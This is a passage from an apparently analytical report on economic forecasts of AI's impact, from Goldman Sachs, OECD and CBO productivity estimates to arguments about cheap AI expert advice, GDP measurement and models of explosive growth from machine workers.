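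The J-curve makes it reasonable to expect AI's gains to arrive late. It can't show that they will arrive, because a firm that spends two years on a useless reorganisation has the same figures for years 1 and 2.

### How Goldman Sachs got 1.5 points

The 2023 report by Hatzius and colleagues is probably the best-known forecast in the middle group. It estimates that generative AI could raise annual American labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points for ten years, roughly doubling its recent pace.

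The calculation starts with O*NET, the American database of occupations, which sorts work into 39 kinds of activity and rates difficulty from 1 to 7. The Goldman economists judged that AI could handle 13 of the activities, up to level 4. Working out the interest cost of financing a new building is level 4, while analysing what medical care costs across all American hospitals is level 6. They ruled out jobs that are largely physical or outdoors. On these assumptions AI could do a quarter of all current work, including 46 percent of the work in office support, 44 percent in law and 6 percent in construction.

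They then divided jobs into three groups. They assumed AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half the work, which make up 7 percent of employment. Most of those workers would find new jobs that are only slightly less productive. Another 63 percent of workers would keep their jobs and become more productive, and the remaining 30 percent would see no effect. They based the gain for the 63 percent on five studies of companies that had adopted AI, including one study co-written by Acemoglu. Productivity at those companies grew 1.7 to 6.8 percentage points a year faster, with a median of 2.6.

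Most of the 1.5 points depends on the five studies, since the estimate is still 1.2 points if AI replaces nobody. But the studies date from 2019 to 2022, before ChatGPT had spread. Companies that adopt a technology early are also often better run already, so some of their faster growth may not be due to AI.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If AI can only manage level 2 tasks, such as skimming a short article for its main point, the gain is 0.3 points a year, compared with 2.9 at level 6. By late 2026, level 4 looks too low for office work, since AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day. Speed also matters, because spreading the same gains over 20 years instead of ten halves the yearly figure.

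The report's other famous number is a 7 percent rise in world GDP, or almost $7 trillion a year. This is hard to reconcile with the report's estimate of 1.4 points a year for global productivity, which compounds to about 15 percent in ten years. An expected delay in poorer countries may explain some of the difference. In a later article, Goldman Sachs says AI could add at most 15 percent to world GDP in the long run.

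### What Goldman forecasts now

Goldman never used the 1.5-point estimate in its main forecast. In October 2023 it added 0.1 points to its forecast of American GDP growth for 2027, rising to 0.4 points in 2034, which brought forecast growth in 2034 to 2.3 percent, as Advisor Perspectives (2023) reported. The 1.5-point estimate applies to ten years of widespread adoption, with no fixed start date. The bank expected the smaller increases to appear in the statistics, so its forecast fits this report's definition of the modest view.

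Two years of rapid progress in AI barely changed this outlook. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) projects that productivity will grow 1.7 percent a year until 2029 and 1.9 percent in the early 2030s. Over the same periods, it projects that potential GDP, the most an economy can produce without overheating, will grow 2.1 percent and then 2.3 percent a year. The bank lists faster adoption and human-level AI as the main reasons growth might be higher.

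Goldman Sachs' shorter-term forecasts focus more on spending on AI than on its use. The bank's *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) puts AI's current net contribution to measured American growth at about 0.1 percentage points. In November 2026 the bank forecast growth of 2.4 percent for 2027 and named AI as the main driver of business investment, according to Eastmoney's *高盛2027年经济展望* (2026).

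### The OECD and official forecasters

In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a range of forecasts that covers much of the middle view. Its economists expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over a decade in the United States and Britain, which have large finance and technology sectors. They expect gains up to 50 percent smaller in several other big economies. According to Cunningham, the method assumes that AI cuts the cost of a task by about 30 percent and combines this with each industry's exposure to AI and likely adoption of it. The OECD then adjusts the total upward because gains in one industry lower costs for its customers, and downward because industries where productivity grows slowly become a larger part of the economy.

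There are fewer independent estimates than published forecasts, because some forecasts borrow numbers or methods from others. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, modelled a gain of 1.5 percentage points a year, a figure it took from Goldman and from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. An International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff paper on Europe adapts Acemoglu's formula and also gets a small gain of about 1 percent in total over five years, or 0.2 points a year. Its economists stopped at five years because they didn't think the formula could capture longer-term changes.

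Official budget forecasts are even more cautious. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares the projections that Congress uses. According to BMO, a Canadian bank, the CBO expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, which would make output 1 percent higher by 2036. The CBO's first report on AI suggested that the technology could transform society as the steam engine and electrification did, in a passage quoted by the House Budget Committee. But its forecast is much narrower and considers the widespread adoption of AI applications "currently in production", according to Quartz. That limit is defensible for a budget agency, but it leaves out most of what AI may be able to do by 2036.

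CBO (2026) expects AI to speed up productivity growth while an ageing population holds back the supply of workers. In CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), potential GDP grows 2.1 percent a year until 2030, the same rate Goldman forecasts for the late 2020s. CBO then expects growth to slow to 1.8 percent because productivity grows more slowly, while Goldman expects AI to raise growth to 2.3 percent. Not all of that half-point gap is due to AI, but the two forecasts will be easiest to tell apart in the early 2030s. The Trump administration expects growth of 3 percent a year, according to AEI, a conservative think tank.

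The Federal Reserve publishes its policymakers' growth projections without a separate figure for AI, but AI has entered the argument over interest rates. In February 2026, Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026) reported that Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to chair the Fed, had adopted the administration's argument that an AI productivity boost justifies lower rates, because an economy that can produce more can grow faster without inflation. The CBO, by contrast, treats faster productivity growth as one reason interest rates will stay above their average of the past decade. Both effects are possible, since higher productivity holds down prices but also makes firms want to borrow and invest more.

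### The 2 percent trend

American growth per person never stayed above 2 percent for long, even after the arrival of electricity and computers. The middle view partly explains this, because it predicts a temporary boom. An extra 0.8 percentage points of growth a year for ten years makes a country about 8 percent richer, which is hard to see on a chart where income rises twentyfold. Productivity growth has also varied much more than the long trend suggests. Justin Fox writes in The Spokesman-Review that it was very fast in the mid-twentieth century, slowed in the 1970s and 1980s, then recovered for about a decade before the recession that began in 2007.

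This doesn't fully answer the objection. If each boom had added to steady growth, income would have stayed above the old trend, but slumps followed. Perhaps, as Jones suggests, each new technology mostly makes up for the fading gains from the last one.

Goldman Sachs largely accepts this, which is why 1.5 points fell to 0.4. Its economists say that information technology has been the main source of productivity growth in large economies for 20 to 30 years, so adding AI to the existing trend would count some of the same progress twice. They also cite research showing that TFP growth tends to slow as countries develop, except in rare episodes such as the first two industrial revolutions.

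The objection therefore counts more against forecasts of very fast total growth than against a large effect of AI. By Aghion and Bunel's figures, American labour productivity grew only 1 percent a year from 2008 to 2017. From there, a boom as big as the computer boom would raise growth to 1.8 percent, and one as big as the electricity boom would raise it to 2.3 percent. Both rates would be ordinary by the standards of the past century, even though AI would account for nearly half of the growth in the first case and more than half in the second.

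AI could still break the pattern if it makes research more productive. Aghion and Bunel compare AI to calculus, which made new physics possible, and to better glass polishing, which led to the discovery of microorganisms. They expect this effect to raise growth permanently but say its size is hard to estimate.

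## The argument that AI makes expert advice cheap

In a March 2026 Bloomberg Opinion column, republished by Advisor Perspectives, Gautam Mukunda writes that he thinks AI will do more for the economy by advising people who now go without professional help than by replacing professionals. Most economic forecasts for AI start instead from work that somebody already pays for. Nearly 50 million Americans go to court each year without a lawyer. Millions of freelancers and small business owners make tax decisions on their own because accountants charge $150 to $400 an hour, which would use up any savings they found. Mukunda argues that AI can do this neglected work without being brilliant, as long as it is cheap.

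### Advice that nobody sells

Economists say a market is missing when a sale would benefit both sides but no seller can make a profit at a price the buyer would accept. Suppose legal advice is worth $80 to a tenant who is disputing a deposit with her landlord, but the cheapest lawyer in town charges $300, so she goes without. She would still go without if a lawyer cut the fee to $200, because she won't buy advice unless it costs less than $80. A chatbot that gives the same advice for $5 leaves her $75 better off.

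Buyers also expect less when they pay less. A client who pays $1,000 an hour wants nearly perfect work, but the tenant might be content with advice half as useful as a lawyer's, which would be worth $40 to her and cost $5. Mukunda therefore believes AI companies are pursuing the wrong goal when they spend heavily on improving their best models.

Mukunda answers the objection that a chatbot is a poor substitute for a lawyer by saying that most of these people would otherwise get no help at all. That is a good answer as long as bad advice does no harm. But suppose one answer in five contains a mistake that costs the tenant $400. On average she gains $64 from the good answers (0.8 × $80) and loses $80 from the bad ones (0.2 × $400), so she would do better with no advice, even if the chatbot were free. If only one answer in twenty is bad, she gains $56 on average. AI therefore has to be reliable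 as well as cheap, and how reliable depends on what a mistake would cost.

### Who can use the advice

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, makes a version of the argument that depends less on the client. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), he suggests that AI could let workers with some training do tasks now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other highly paid experts. More people could then supply expert services, which would lower the price of those services. He cites research by Emily Dohrman and Bruce Fallick showing that the prices of health care and education have risen by around 200 and 600 percent, respectively, relative to American household incomes over four decades.

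Autor's example is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with a master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. American employment of nurse practitioners nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Electronic medical records helped them make good decisions, but Autor mostly credits institutions. Nurses and doctors had to set up training programmes and a certification system, then win changes in the law against opposition from the American Medical Association. The occupation dates from the early 1960s, so the process took decades. If AI-assisted paralegals or medical technicians need similar permission, cheaper computing won't help them get it sooner.

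Autor is much less hopeful about people with no training. He imagines using a YouTube video to replace the fuse box in his own old house. The video helps someone who knows how to handle high-voltage wiring, but an amateur risks a fire when the real fuse box differs from the one on screen. On this view, Mukunda's tenant can safely use AI for a letter about her deposit, but perhaps not for a trial. Autor says he is describing what is possible, not making a forecast, and he gives no growth figure.

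### Forecasts of nearly free expertise

Investors and executives go further. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said on American television in February 2025 that "great medical advice, great tutoring" would become free and commonplace within a decade, NBC DFW reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked in March 2026 of selling intelligence as a utility "on a meter", according to the business school IMD. Neither gave a growth forecast with these remarks.

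Vinod Khosla, who runs the investment firm Khosla Ventures, predicts in *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (2024) that "virtually every kind of expertise will be near free", from cancer medicine to structural engineering. He was OpenAI's first institutional investor, so he stands to gain if the forecast comes true. He thinks annual GDP growth could rise from 2 percent to 5 percent or more over the next 50 years, which would bring American GDP per person to about $1 million. An extra three points a year is at the top of the middle range of forecasts, but few economists in that range expect the boost to last close to 50 years.

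By 2026 Khosla was predicting much faster change. Lichtenberg (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*, quotes him as saying that $15 trillion of American GDP is labour and "will mostly go away". Khosla also predicted that by 2040, $10,000 would buy more than a $100,000 income does now, which implies that prices would fall about 15 percent a year. If incomes held steady, living standards would rise 18 percent a year, but Khosla expects many incomes to disappear too, so the prediction can't be turned into a growth rate. He looks to governments to share out the gains. In July he added that abundance would arrive "only if the politics permits" (Fortune, 2026).

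### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Mukunda cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of AI performance falls roughly 50-fold a year. That is the middle of a range from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the task. Epoch's newer estimate is lower, at 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, base it on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, an OpenAI model needed about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on a hard science exam. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

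The older estimate uses the price of a token, which is a word or part of a word, while the newer one uses the cost of answering a whole question. Recent models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so the cost of an answer falls more slowly than the price of a token. The decline also slows with time, from about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score to 4.7-fold two years later. Nils Lehr, in a comment on the article, pointed out that AI companies run at a loss, so investors are paying for some of the decline.

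Business customers have seen smaller savings. Phillips (2026) reports in *The AI boom has a new complication* that companies using the payments platform Ramp paid $1.22 per million tokens in late February 2026 and 48 percent less by October. Price cuts explain part of the drop. In July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent, to 20 cents per million input tokens, according to Woolf (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. But companies have also switched to weaker models. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the most advanced models' share of usage fell from 53 to 45 percent in about a month.

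Two economic studies build price indexes from the list prices of many models. Both compare a simple index, which follows the same model from one period to the next, with one that adjusts for quality. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds a smaller quality-adjusted price decline than *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). The table uses the September version of Zhu's paper. A November revision lowered the estimated declines to about 40 percent a year with the quality adjustment and 7 percent without it.

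| What is measured | Change in price |
|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given test score (Roodman and Bye) | −92% a year (13-fold) |
| List prices, adjusted for quality (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*) | −71% a year |
| List prices, adjusted for quality (Zhu, September) | about −52% a year |
| List prices of the same models over time (Zhu, September) | about −9.5% a year |
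| What firms on Ramp pay per token (Phillips) | −48% in about eight months |

The first row is the most relevant to someone who needs a fixed standard of advice and will use whichever model is cheapest, while the other rows are more relevant to the average buyer. Zhu can't show that the cost of a completed task has fallen at all, because reasoning models use so many more tokens.

The differences hardly matter for the tenant. If her case took as much computing as 200 of those exam questions, it would have cost $60 in early 2025, close to her $80 limit, and about 8 cents in mid-2026. The price of computing is largely no longer the obstacle to getting small pieces of advice. It is harder to tell whether people do better once they have the advice.

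### What human consultants achieved

Mukunda's best evidence comes from two randomised trials of human advice. In Mexico, Miriam Bruhn, Dean Karlan and Antoinette Schoar studied 432 small and medium-sized firms, 150 of which got a year of subsidised consulting. Employment at those firms rose by about 50 percent relative to the others, and the gain persisted five years after the programme ended. In India, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues sent consultants into textile factories. Productivity rose 17 percent, profits rose more, and the firms opened new plants within three years. Mukunda concludes that the firms were willing to take expert advice but hadn't been able to get it.

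These results show that many firms could be much better run, but they are weaker evidence about AI. The Indian consultants spent months in the factories, helped managers set up routines for tracking quality, stock and repairs, and came back to check that the changes had happened. They could also see problems that the owners hadn't thought to mention, whereas a chatbot answers the questions an owner thinks to ask.

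The numbers also can't be scaled up directly to a country, because many of the people a small firm hires leave other jobs, and some of its new customers come from competitors. The 17 percent rise in productivity is a better guide to what an economy could gain than the 50 percent rise in employment, but the Indian trial covered only 17 firms.

### What AI advisers have achieved so far

The closest test of Mukunda's claim took place in Kenya. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 640 small business owners a GPT-4 assistant for business advice and tracked everyone's revenues and profits over five months. Their paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no average effect distinguishable from zero. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports the same result.

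The average seems to combine two opposite effects. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by just over 15 percent, while struggling owners did about 8 percent worse. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. According to Otis and colleagues, the difference came from which suggestions the owners chose and how they carried them out. Results for subgroups are less certain than the overall result, so the exact percentages may not hold up elsewhere. Still, the pattern is a problem for the missing-market argument, because the owners who most needed a consultant seemed to do worse with a cheap one.

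This result is also the opposite of what well-known experiments on office work found. In Noy and Zhang's writing study, the weakest writers improved most, and with ChatGPT they reached about the level of the median writer without it. A press release is easy to judge, and the AI can write most of it. Advice to cut prices or add a product line may be right for one shop and ruinous for the one next door, and the owner has to decide whether to follow it. A newer model would probably give better suggestions than GPT-4 did, but whether it would help struggling owners depends more on whether it can learn enough about a particular business to rule out the bad ideas.

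In a medical experiment that Autor describes, access to AI also failed to improve performance. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues randomly gave radiologists AI predictions that were at least as accurate as those of nearly two-thirds of the doctors, but the doctors' diagnoses got no better. They often overruled the AI's confident predictions and followed its uncertain ones. Autor concludes that doctors need training in how to use such tools. The AI may also sometimes do better alone. Using it that way would cut costs further but would require far greater changes in medical law.

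Results from training are a little more encouraging. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) tested Vantage, an AI program for practising business skills. Students who used it scored 67.6 percent on a final business plan, against 60.5 percent for those who didn't. But the comparison covers only 52 students, 16 of them in the control group, and the difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Writing a better plan also may not lead to a better business.

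Trials of human consultants show much larger and more consistent gains than those of AI advice. Some of the gap may close as models improve, since GPT-4 is now several generations old. For now, the economic case for cheap AI advice depends on that advice working like a consultant's, but the best direct test found no average benefit.

### When both sides have an adviser

Even good advice may add nothing to the economy if everyone gets it. Turner (2025), a former head of Britain's financial regulator, argues that a large and probably growing share of economic activity is a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. For example, two companies might be suing each other over $1 million, each with an even chance of winning. If AI helps one company's lawyers find twice as many useful precedents, that company's chances improve, but they return to 50:50 once the other company buys the same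 software. Turner makes the same point about marketing departments that use AI to compete for the same customers. He adds that people have predicted the automation of legal work for at least two decades, yet employment and pay in commercial law have kept growing.

The objection applies to some of Mukunda's examples. If the tenant wins back $80 that her landlord would have kept, she gains $80 and the landlord loses it. Likewise, when a freelancer finds a missed tax deduction, the government loses what the freelancer gains. Both outcomes may be fairer than the alternative, particularly if the landlord already had a lawyer, but neither makes the country richer.

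Much expert advice, however, helps one party without taking anything from another, as when a factory learns to waste less yarn or a patient gets the right drug. Legal advice can also create value, for example when a clear contract prevents a dispute or a realistic estimate of the odds persuades both sides to settle early. Turner's argument is a good reason to discount forecasts that treat every hour of legal or marketing work as equally useful, but it doesn't show that the gains from expert advice cancel out in general.

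GDP figures are a poor guide to which kind of advice people are buying, because household spending on lawyers counts as final output whether the lawyers prevent a dispute or prolong it.

### An $8,000 memo for $20

Suppose a family pays a lawyer $8,000 for a memo on how to divide an estate. The next year, a similar family gets an equally good memo from a $20 AI subscription. Spending on legal advice drops by $7,980, which a naive reader of the accounts would take to mean that the economy has shrunk.

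Statisticians avoid this by dividing spending by a price index. A correct index would show a 99.75 percent fall in the price of such a memo, so $20 now buys what $8,000 bought before, and the real output of legal advice is unchanged. The family also has $7,980 left for other things, and the lawyer has time to do other work. If statisticians treat the subscription as an unrelated product, the real output of legal advice appears to fall from $8,000 to $20. Measured total output then depends on what happens to the lawyer.

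| Contribution to real GDP, at the old prices | Correct price index | Subscription treated as an unrelated product |
|---|---|---|
| Before | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| After, if the lawyer moves to other work worth $7,980 | $15,980 | $8,000 |
| After, if the lawyer finds no other work | $8,000 | $20 |

Using the wrong price index hides a gain of $7,980 in one case and shows a loss that didn't happen in the other. Khosla's warning that $15 trillion of labour income will "go away" seems to describe the bottom right-hand cell, but falling prices alone don't reduce real GDP. The gain in the table comes entirely from the lawyer's new work, so the result depends heavily on whether people who lose expert jobs find other work.

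The calculation changes if the buyer is a company, because its legal costs are not final output. The company's profit rises by $7,980 and the law firm's income falls by the same amount, so GDP doesn't change until the lawyer does other work. An error in the price index for legal advice also mostly cancels out, since it understates the law firm's sales and the company's purchases by the same amount. The measurement problem therefore mainly concerns advice to households.

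The benefit to new clients is harder to measure, even with good data. The tenant who never used to buy advice now gets some for $5, and it is worth $80 to her. It would be counted as $300 at the old price and $5 at the new one. American statisticians average the growth rates calculated with old and new prices, and the result may be too high or too low.

An accurate price index is also hard to produce. According to Zhu, the methods that statistical agencies use for software follow the price of the same product over time, so they miss most of the quality-adjusted decline in AI prices. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds a larger discrepancy. Quality-adjusted prices fell 71 percent a year, but an index that follows the same models and weights them by use rose about 11 percent a year because two popular models ended their introductory discounts. Such methods also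 can't capture a switch from a lawyer to a chatbot, because the two are different products.

Turner concludes more gloomily that "the more powerful a technology, the more rapidly it disappears from measured GDP". In his column, as printed in Gulf Times, he imagines a drug in 2070 that gives everyone a hundred years of perfect health and costs almost nothing to make. Sales of the drug would indeed add little to GDP, but healthy people could work for longer and would need fewer hospitals, and both effects would raise GDP. Turner's rule describes spending on a technology, which is a poor measure of its effect on the rest of the economy.

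### A one-time gain

The direct gains to people like the tenant are small relative to the whole economy. If all 50 million Americans who go to court without a lawyer gained $75 each, the total would be $3.75 billion, or about 0.01 percent of GDP. At $1,000 each, it would be less than 0.2 percent.

Better-run firms could matter more. If AI advice made firms producing a fifth of GDP 17 percent more productive, the same gain as in the Indian factories, national output would rise by about 3.4 percent. Spread over ten years, that would add about a third of a percentage point to annual growth. If firms instead responded as the Kenyan businesses did on average, there would be no detectable gain.

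Either way, this is a level effect, which is complete once every client who wants advice has it and every firm has adopted the practices that suit it. Further price cuts add little, because a price can't fall below zero. Replacing the $300 lawyer with a $20 service saves $280. If the service then becomes 13 times cheaper, that saves about $18 more, and another proportional cut of the same size saves less than $1.50.

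The savings in any one profession are limited, as Khosla's example of American doctors shows. He puts their pay at $300 billion to $400 billion a year and asks what would happen if AI cut medical costs by 90 percent. He doubts that people would use ten times as much care, since cheaper treatment doesn't lead to more broken bones. Companies wouldn't want ten times as many audits either. Doctors' pay is a little over 1 percent of GDP, so saving 90 percent of it would be a one-time gain of about 1 percent of GDP.

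Khosla's growth forecast requires far larger savings. If work that uses a share *s* of the economy's resources gets 90 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with only 1 − 0.9*s* of its resources, and total output can rise to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9*s*) times its old level. This assumes that people keep buying everything in the same proportions and that the freed resources are useful elsewhere. After ten years, a country growing at 5 percent a year would be 34 percent richer than if it had grown at 2 percent, which requires *s* to be about 28 percent. After 50 years, it would be 4.3 times as rich as if it had grown at 2 percent, which requires *s* to be about 85 percent.

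Doctors, lawyers, accountants and tutors make up far less than 85 percent of an economy. Growth that fast for that long would have to come from a steady flow of new ideas or from machines that also do physical work. Khosla writes in his essay that there could be a billion two-legged robots within 25 years.

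## The transformative view: machines that replace labour remove the limit on growth

Khosla's billion robots could raise growth for much longer than cheap legal advice, because a factory whose robots build more robots can keep expanding. Most forecasts of growth of 10 percent a year or more depend on some version of this argument. It doesn't require a burst of new inventions once the machines exist, only that they can do the work people do now, including the work of making more machines. (Automated research could speed growth up further, but that is a separate argument.)

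### Why adding machines usually stops paying

An economy with a fixed number of workers and $100 of capital might produce $40 of goods a year and invest 20 percent of that, or $8. If $5 of the capital wears out, the economy ends the year with $103 of capital. Output grows by less than the 3 percent increase in capital because there are no extra workers to use it. If capital has a weight of 0.35 in production, a common estimate, output rises by only about 1 percent.

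Each further dollar of capital adds less output than the one before, and growth stops when yearly investment is just enough to replace what wears out. By then the economy has about twice its original capital but only 29 percent more output. A higher investment rate delays this but doesn't prevent it. At 40 percent, growth stops when the economy has six times its original capital and 87 percent more output.

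New technology has kept real economies growing despite this limit. Trammell and Korinek explain that labour is the bottleneck because investment can give an economy more machines but not more workers. AI could change that by creating "digital workers", as Golub notes in a review published by Epoch AI.

### When machines can do all the work

Suppose robots and software can do everything that workers do. The extra $3 of capital can now include extra robot workers as well as extra equipment for them, so output rises by the full 3 percent. Output per unit of capital stays at 0.4 however much capital there is. Call this ratio *A*, the capital stock *K*, the share of output invested *s* and the share of capital that wears out each year *d*. Then:

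output = *A* × *K*

increase in capital = *s* × *A* × *K* − *d* × *K*

Dividing the second line by *K* gives the growth rate of capital. Output grows at the same rate, because it is always *A* times the capital stock:

growth = *s* × *A* − *d*

| Share of output invested | Output per unit of capital | Depreciation | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 5% | 3% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 5% | 11% |
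| 20% | 1.2 | 5% | 19% |
| 40% | 1.2 | 5% | 43% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 15% | 1% |

Full automation doesn't guarantee fast growth. In the first row, it lets growth continue without new technology, but only at an ordinary rate of 3 percent. To pass 10 percent, the economy has to invest much more of its output or have machines that quickly earn back their cost. The machines also have to last, because raising depreciation from 5 to 15 percent cuts growth in the second row from 11 percent to 1 percent, and computer chips lose their value much faster than buildings do.

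Trammell and Korinek point out that higher returns can either raise or lower saving, so people would not necessarily invest more. But automation would also shift income from wage earners to owners of capital, who tend to save more.

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a sceptical essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that someone also has to buy all this output. If owners spent their whole income on more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. That would be a problem if the investment share approached 100 percent, but at 40 percent people still consume 60 percent of output, and their consumption grows as fast as the economy. A better version of the objection is that people may not want 11 percent more of what machines make every year, and may prefer to spend their money on services from other people.

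Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would greatly raise growth under almost any standard assumptions. If technology also keeps improving the machines, *A* rises and growth speeds up. Machines can be imperfect replacements for people, as long as the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rises clearly above one.

If wages keep rising, the machines will eventually be worth buying even if they never get cheaper. A robot that can do any job but costs far more than a worker is a bad investment today, but each rise in wages narrows the gap. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth will probably come at some point, whether or not it is close. They don't estimate the probability of any particular scenario.

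In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), firms accumulate data that lets them automate more tasks. Data or capital alone produces only limited growth, but each helps the other accumulate, and together they can produce runaway growth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) expects growth to accelerate once human thinking is no longer essential to production, and physical capital to become the new bottleneck. It also warns that the gains could go to AI systems rather than people.

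### What a machine worker would have to cost

Output per unit of capital depends heavily on the price of a machine that can replace a worker. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate how low that price must be for the economy to grow 30 percent a year. They start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second. If software were as efficient as the brain, the hardware to replace one worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. An economy that invested 20 percent of its output could then grow 30 percent a year. By the rule above, output per unit of capital would be about 1.5 (0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3), nearly four times the figure in the table's first row.

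This calculation ignores depreciation. If 30 percent of the machines wore out each year, the economy would have to invest 40 percent of its output to grow as fast. Erdil and Besiroglu note that some East Asian countries have invested that much.

The $15,000 estimate is also very uncertain. With a higher estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^16 calculations a second, a machine worker costs $150,000, and growth at 20 percent investment drops to about 6 percent before depreciation. Many jobs also need a body, and industrial robots for work such as spot welding cost around $100,000. If every machine worker needed one, growth would be about 7 percent before depreciation. But Erdil and Besiroglu cite evidence that the price of computing halves roughly every two and a half years. At that rate, computing would fall to a sixteenth of its current price in a decade, though robots would have to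 become much cheaper too.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth and find each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. On regulation, they point out that England tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out, and the government had given up by the 1840s. Another objection is that automation could take a long time. If it raised world output 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would not have to reach 30 percent in any year, but it would still average 12 percent a year, so this objection does little to rule out the lower end of the transformative view.

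Even so, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, assuming AI can do nearly all work, and they call estimates below 20 percent unreasonably low. Several objections can together raise serious doubt even if each is unlikely to be right. If nine independent objections each had a 10 percent chance of being right, there would be only a 39 percent chance that all of them were wrong. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections they consider are related, which makes it more likely that all of them are wrong.

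### Epoch AI's model and the $25 trillion

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the transition that the simple rule leaves out, when machines can do some jobs but not others. In the model, investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and software. The resulting computing power lets AI take over more tasks and supplies more digital workers for each task. The extra output then pays for further investment.

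Several of the model's assumptions slow growth. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks AI can't do yet limit the gains from automating the rest. Building quickly costs more than building slowly, and no technology except AI improves. Other assumptions favour growth. AI can eventually do every task, data never runs short, and workers who lose their jobs move smoothly to the remaining tasks. A single planner who knows all this in advance decides how much the world invests.

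The model starts with world output of $110 trillion and $450 trillion of capital, of which 6.5 percent wears out each year. With the world's saving rate of about 27 percent, the simple rule gives almost no growth (0.27 × 0.24 − 0.065 ≈ 0), because Epoch AI estimated the capital stock by assuming that saving roughly replaces what wears out. Nearly all the growth in the model therefore comes from AI.

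Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that economic growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year when it can do 50 to 70 percent. They then made their model more cautious by assuming that investors are unsure how much AI can automate, developers capture less of the benefit of their research, and workers who lose their jobs can't move to new tasks. Growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

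These results depend on how quickly automation happens. Even if AI did 30 percent of tasks in unlimited quantities, output could rise only about 2.5-fold at the default elasticity, assuming that workers moved to the other tasks and capital grew in step. That is growth of 20 percent a year if the rise takes five years, but only 3 percent a year if it takes 30.

Automation is fast in the model partly because the planner spends so much on AI. The model's best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so getting machines that could do all their work even slightly sooner would justify enormous spending. If investors are uncertain and research is less profitable, the best level falls only to about 15 percent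 of world output.

Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they admit that the model may be missing something investors can see. The second explanation seems more likely, because companies competing for a share of $50 trillion in wages are unlikely to underinvest by a factor of 50. The model's dates are also clearly wrong. Its default settings have the world economy growing 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call far too aggressive.

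The model's critics include economists who think it ignores the slow spread of technology and AI researchers who think it underrates how fast software could improve. Potlogea and Ho therefore reject near-certainty either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't, and defend a looser conclusion they call moderate optimism. In 2026, Epoch AI's topic page *Economic impact of AI* said there were strong arguments for transformative effects but that their size and timing were still uncertain.

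### Faster growth in the past

No country has run on machine workers, so evidence about the argument has to come from comparisons. One comparison is with the acceleration of world growth that Davidson traces over 10,000 years. The usual explanation is a feedback loop between people and output. More food supported more people, who produced more and came up with more ideas, which led to more food. The loop broke around 1900, when richer families started having fewer children.

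Machine workers could restore the loop, because an economy with more output could again create more workers. Trammell and Korinek show that the same equations describe both cases, with population in one and capital in the other. This also partly answers the objection that electricity and computers never pushed American growth above its 2 percent trend, since neither invention let the economy make more workers.

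The evidence for the loop is much weaker than the theory. Economists disagree about how well the models fit the unreliable figures for the distant past. Ideas were also part of the old loop, so the history doesn't show what more workers would have achieved alone. The loop has also broken once already, and Erdil and Besiroglu use this to estimate how likely it is to break again. One new bottleneck appeared while growth accelerated about thirtyfold. From this, a rough statistical rule gives a 40 percent chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. They think the true chance is lower, but a single past bottleneck is too little evidence for a precise estimate.

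More recently, China and several of its East Asian neighbours sustained growth of around 10 percent a year for long periods, and China sometimes reached about 15 percent. They did it with high investment, much as in the second row of the table. Their experience shows that a society can build factories, power stations and cities at this pace.

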